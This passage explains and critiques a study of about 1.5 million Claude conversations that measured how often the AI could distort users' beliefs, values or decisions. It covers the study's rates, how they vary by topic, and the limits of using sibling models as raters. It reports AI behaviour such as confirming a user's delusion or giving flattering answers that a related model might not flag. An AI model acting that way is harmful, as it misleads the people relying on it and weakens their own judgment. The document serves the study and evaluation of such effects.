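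A low score may not be the AI's doing, because officials were ignoring councils long before AI. To find out, the city would need to compare the score with that of a department that doesn't use AI. A high score can also mislead, because the council may have formed its new preference by reading the AI's briefings. The department would then be doing what the council wants, but the AI would have had a large influence on that preference.

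Sharma and colleagues looked for this deeper problem in individuals in a study for Anthropic. They searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that the AI could be separating people from their own beliefs, values or choices. The study is not a full test of responsiveness, because the researchers did not change what anyone wanted.

The paper rates each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three dimensions. *Reality distortion* means the AI could give a user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. *Value judgment distortion* means the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. *Action distortion* means the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The table combines Anthropic's published rates of "severe" ratings with the paper's count of conversations in which the distortion seemed to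 have actually happened.

| Dimension | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

(The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so it can exceed the severe rate.)

These rates are low, but they vary by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one dimension, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Because so many conversations are about programming, an average over all of them understates the risk in subjects such as relationships.

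The true number of people affected could be higher. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude. People who adopt a false belief may not know it is false, and those who seemed to have adopted one still rated their conversations favourably.

Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings, and about 60% of the conversations were with a sibling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two may share blind spots. If they would both rate the same flattering answer as reasonable, Opus will not flag it. Opus also wrongly flagged some users as treating Claude as an authority when they had ordered Claude to call them "Master".

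To check the ratings, Sharma and colleagues compared them with human labels and found that more than 95% were within one level. On a four-level scale, agreement within one level can be a weak standard. Suppose people rate 900 of 1,000 conversations "none", 60 "mild", 30 "moderate" and 10 "severe". A rater that always answered "none" would be within one level on 96% of them but would miss every serious case. The check is more convincing if the labelled set contained many serious cases.

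Small labelling errors matter more when the event being counted is rare. Severe reality distortion in 1 of every 1,300 conversations amounts to about 1,150 of the 1.5 million. If the rater wrongly gave that label to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, it would produce about 750 false cases, nearly two thirds of the 1,150. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. The rates are more useful for comparing topics than for estimating how many people AI has disempowered.

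The study also has no record of what users wanted before they started typing. A person who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may be handing over the decision, or may have decided months ago and only need help with the wording. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking people to write down what they want beforehand, letting a random half of them use AI, and checking weeks later whether what they did matches what they wrote. Anthropic suggests interviews, studies that follow people over several conversations, and randomised trials as future work.
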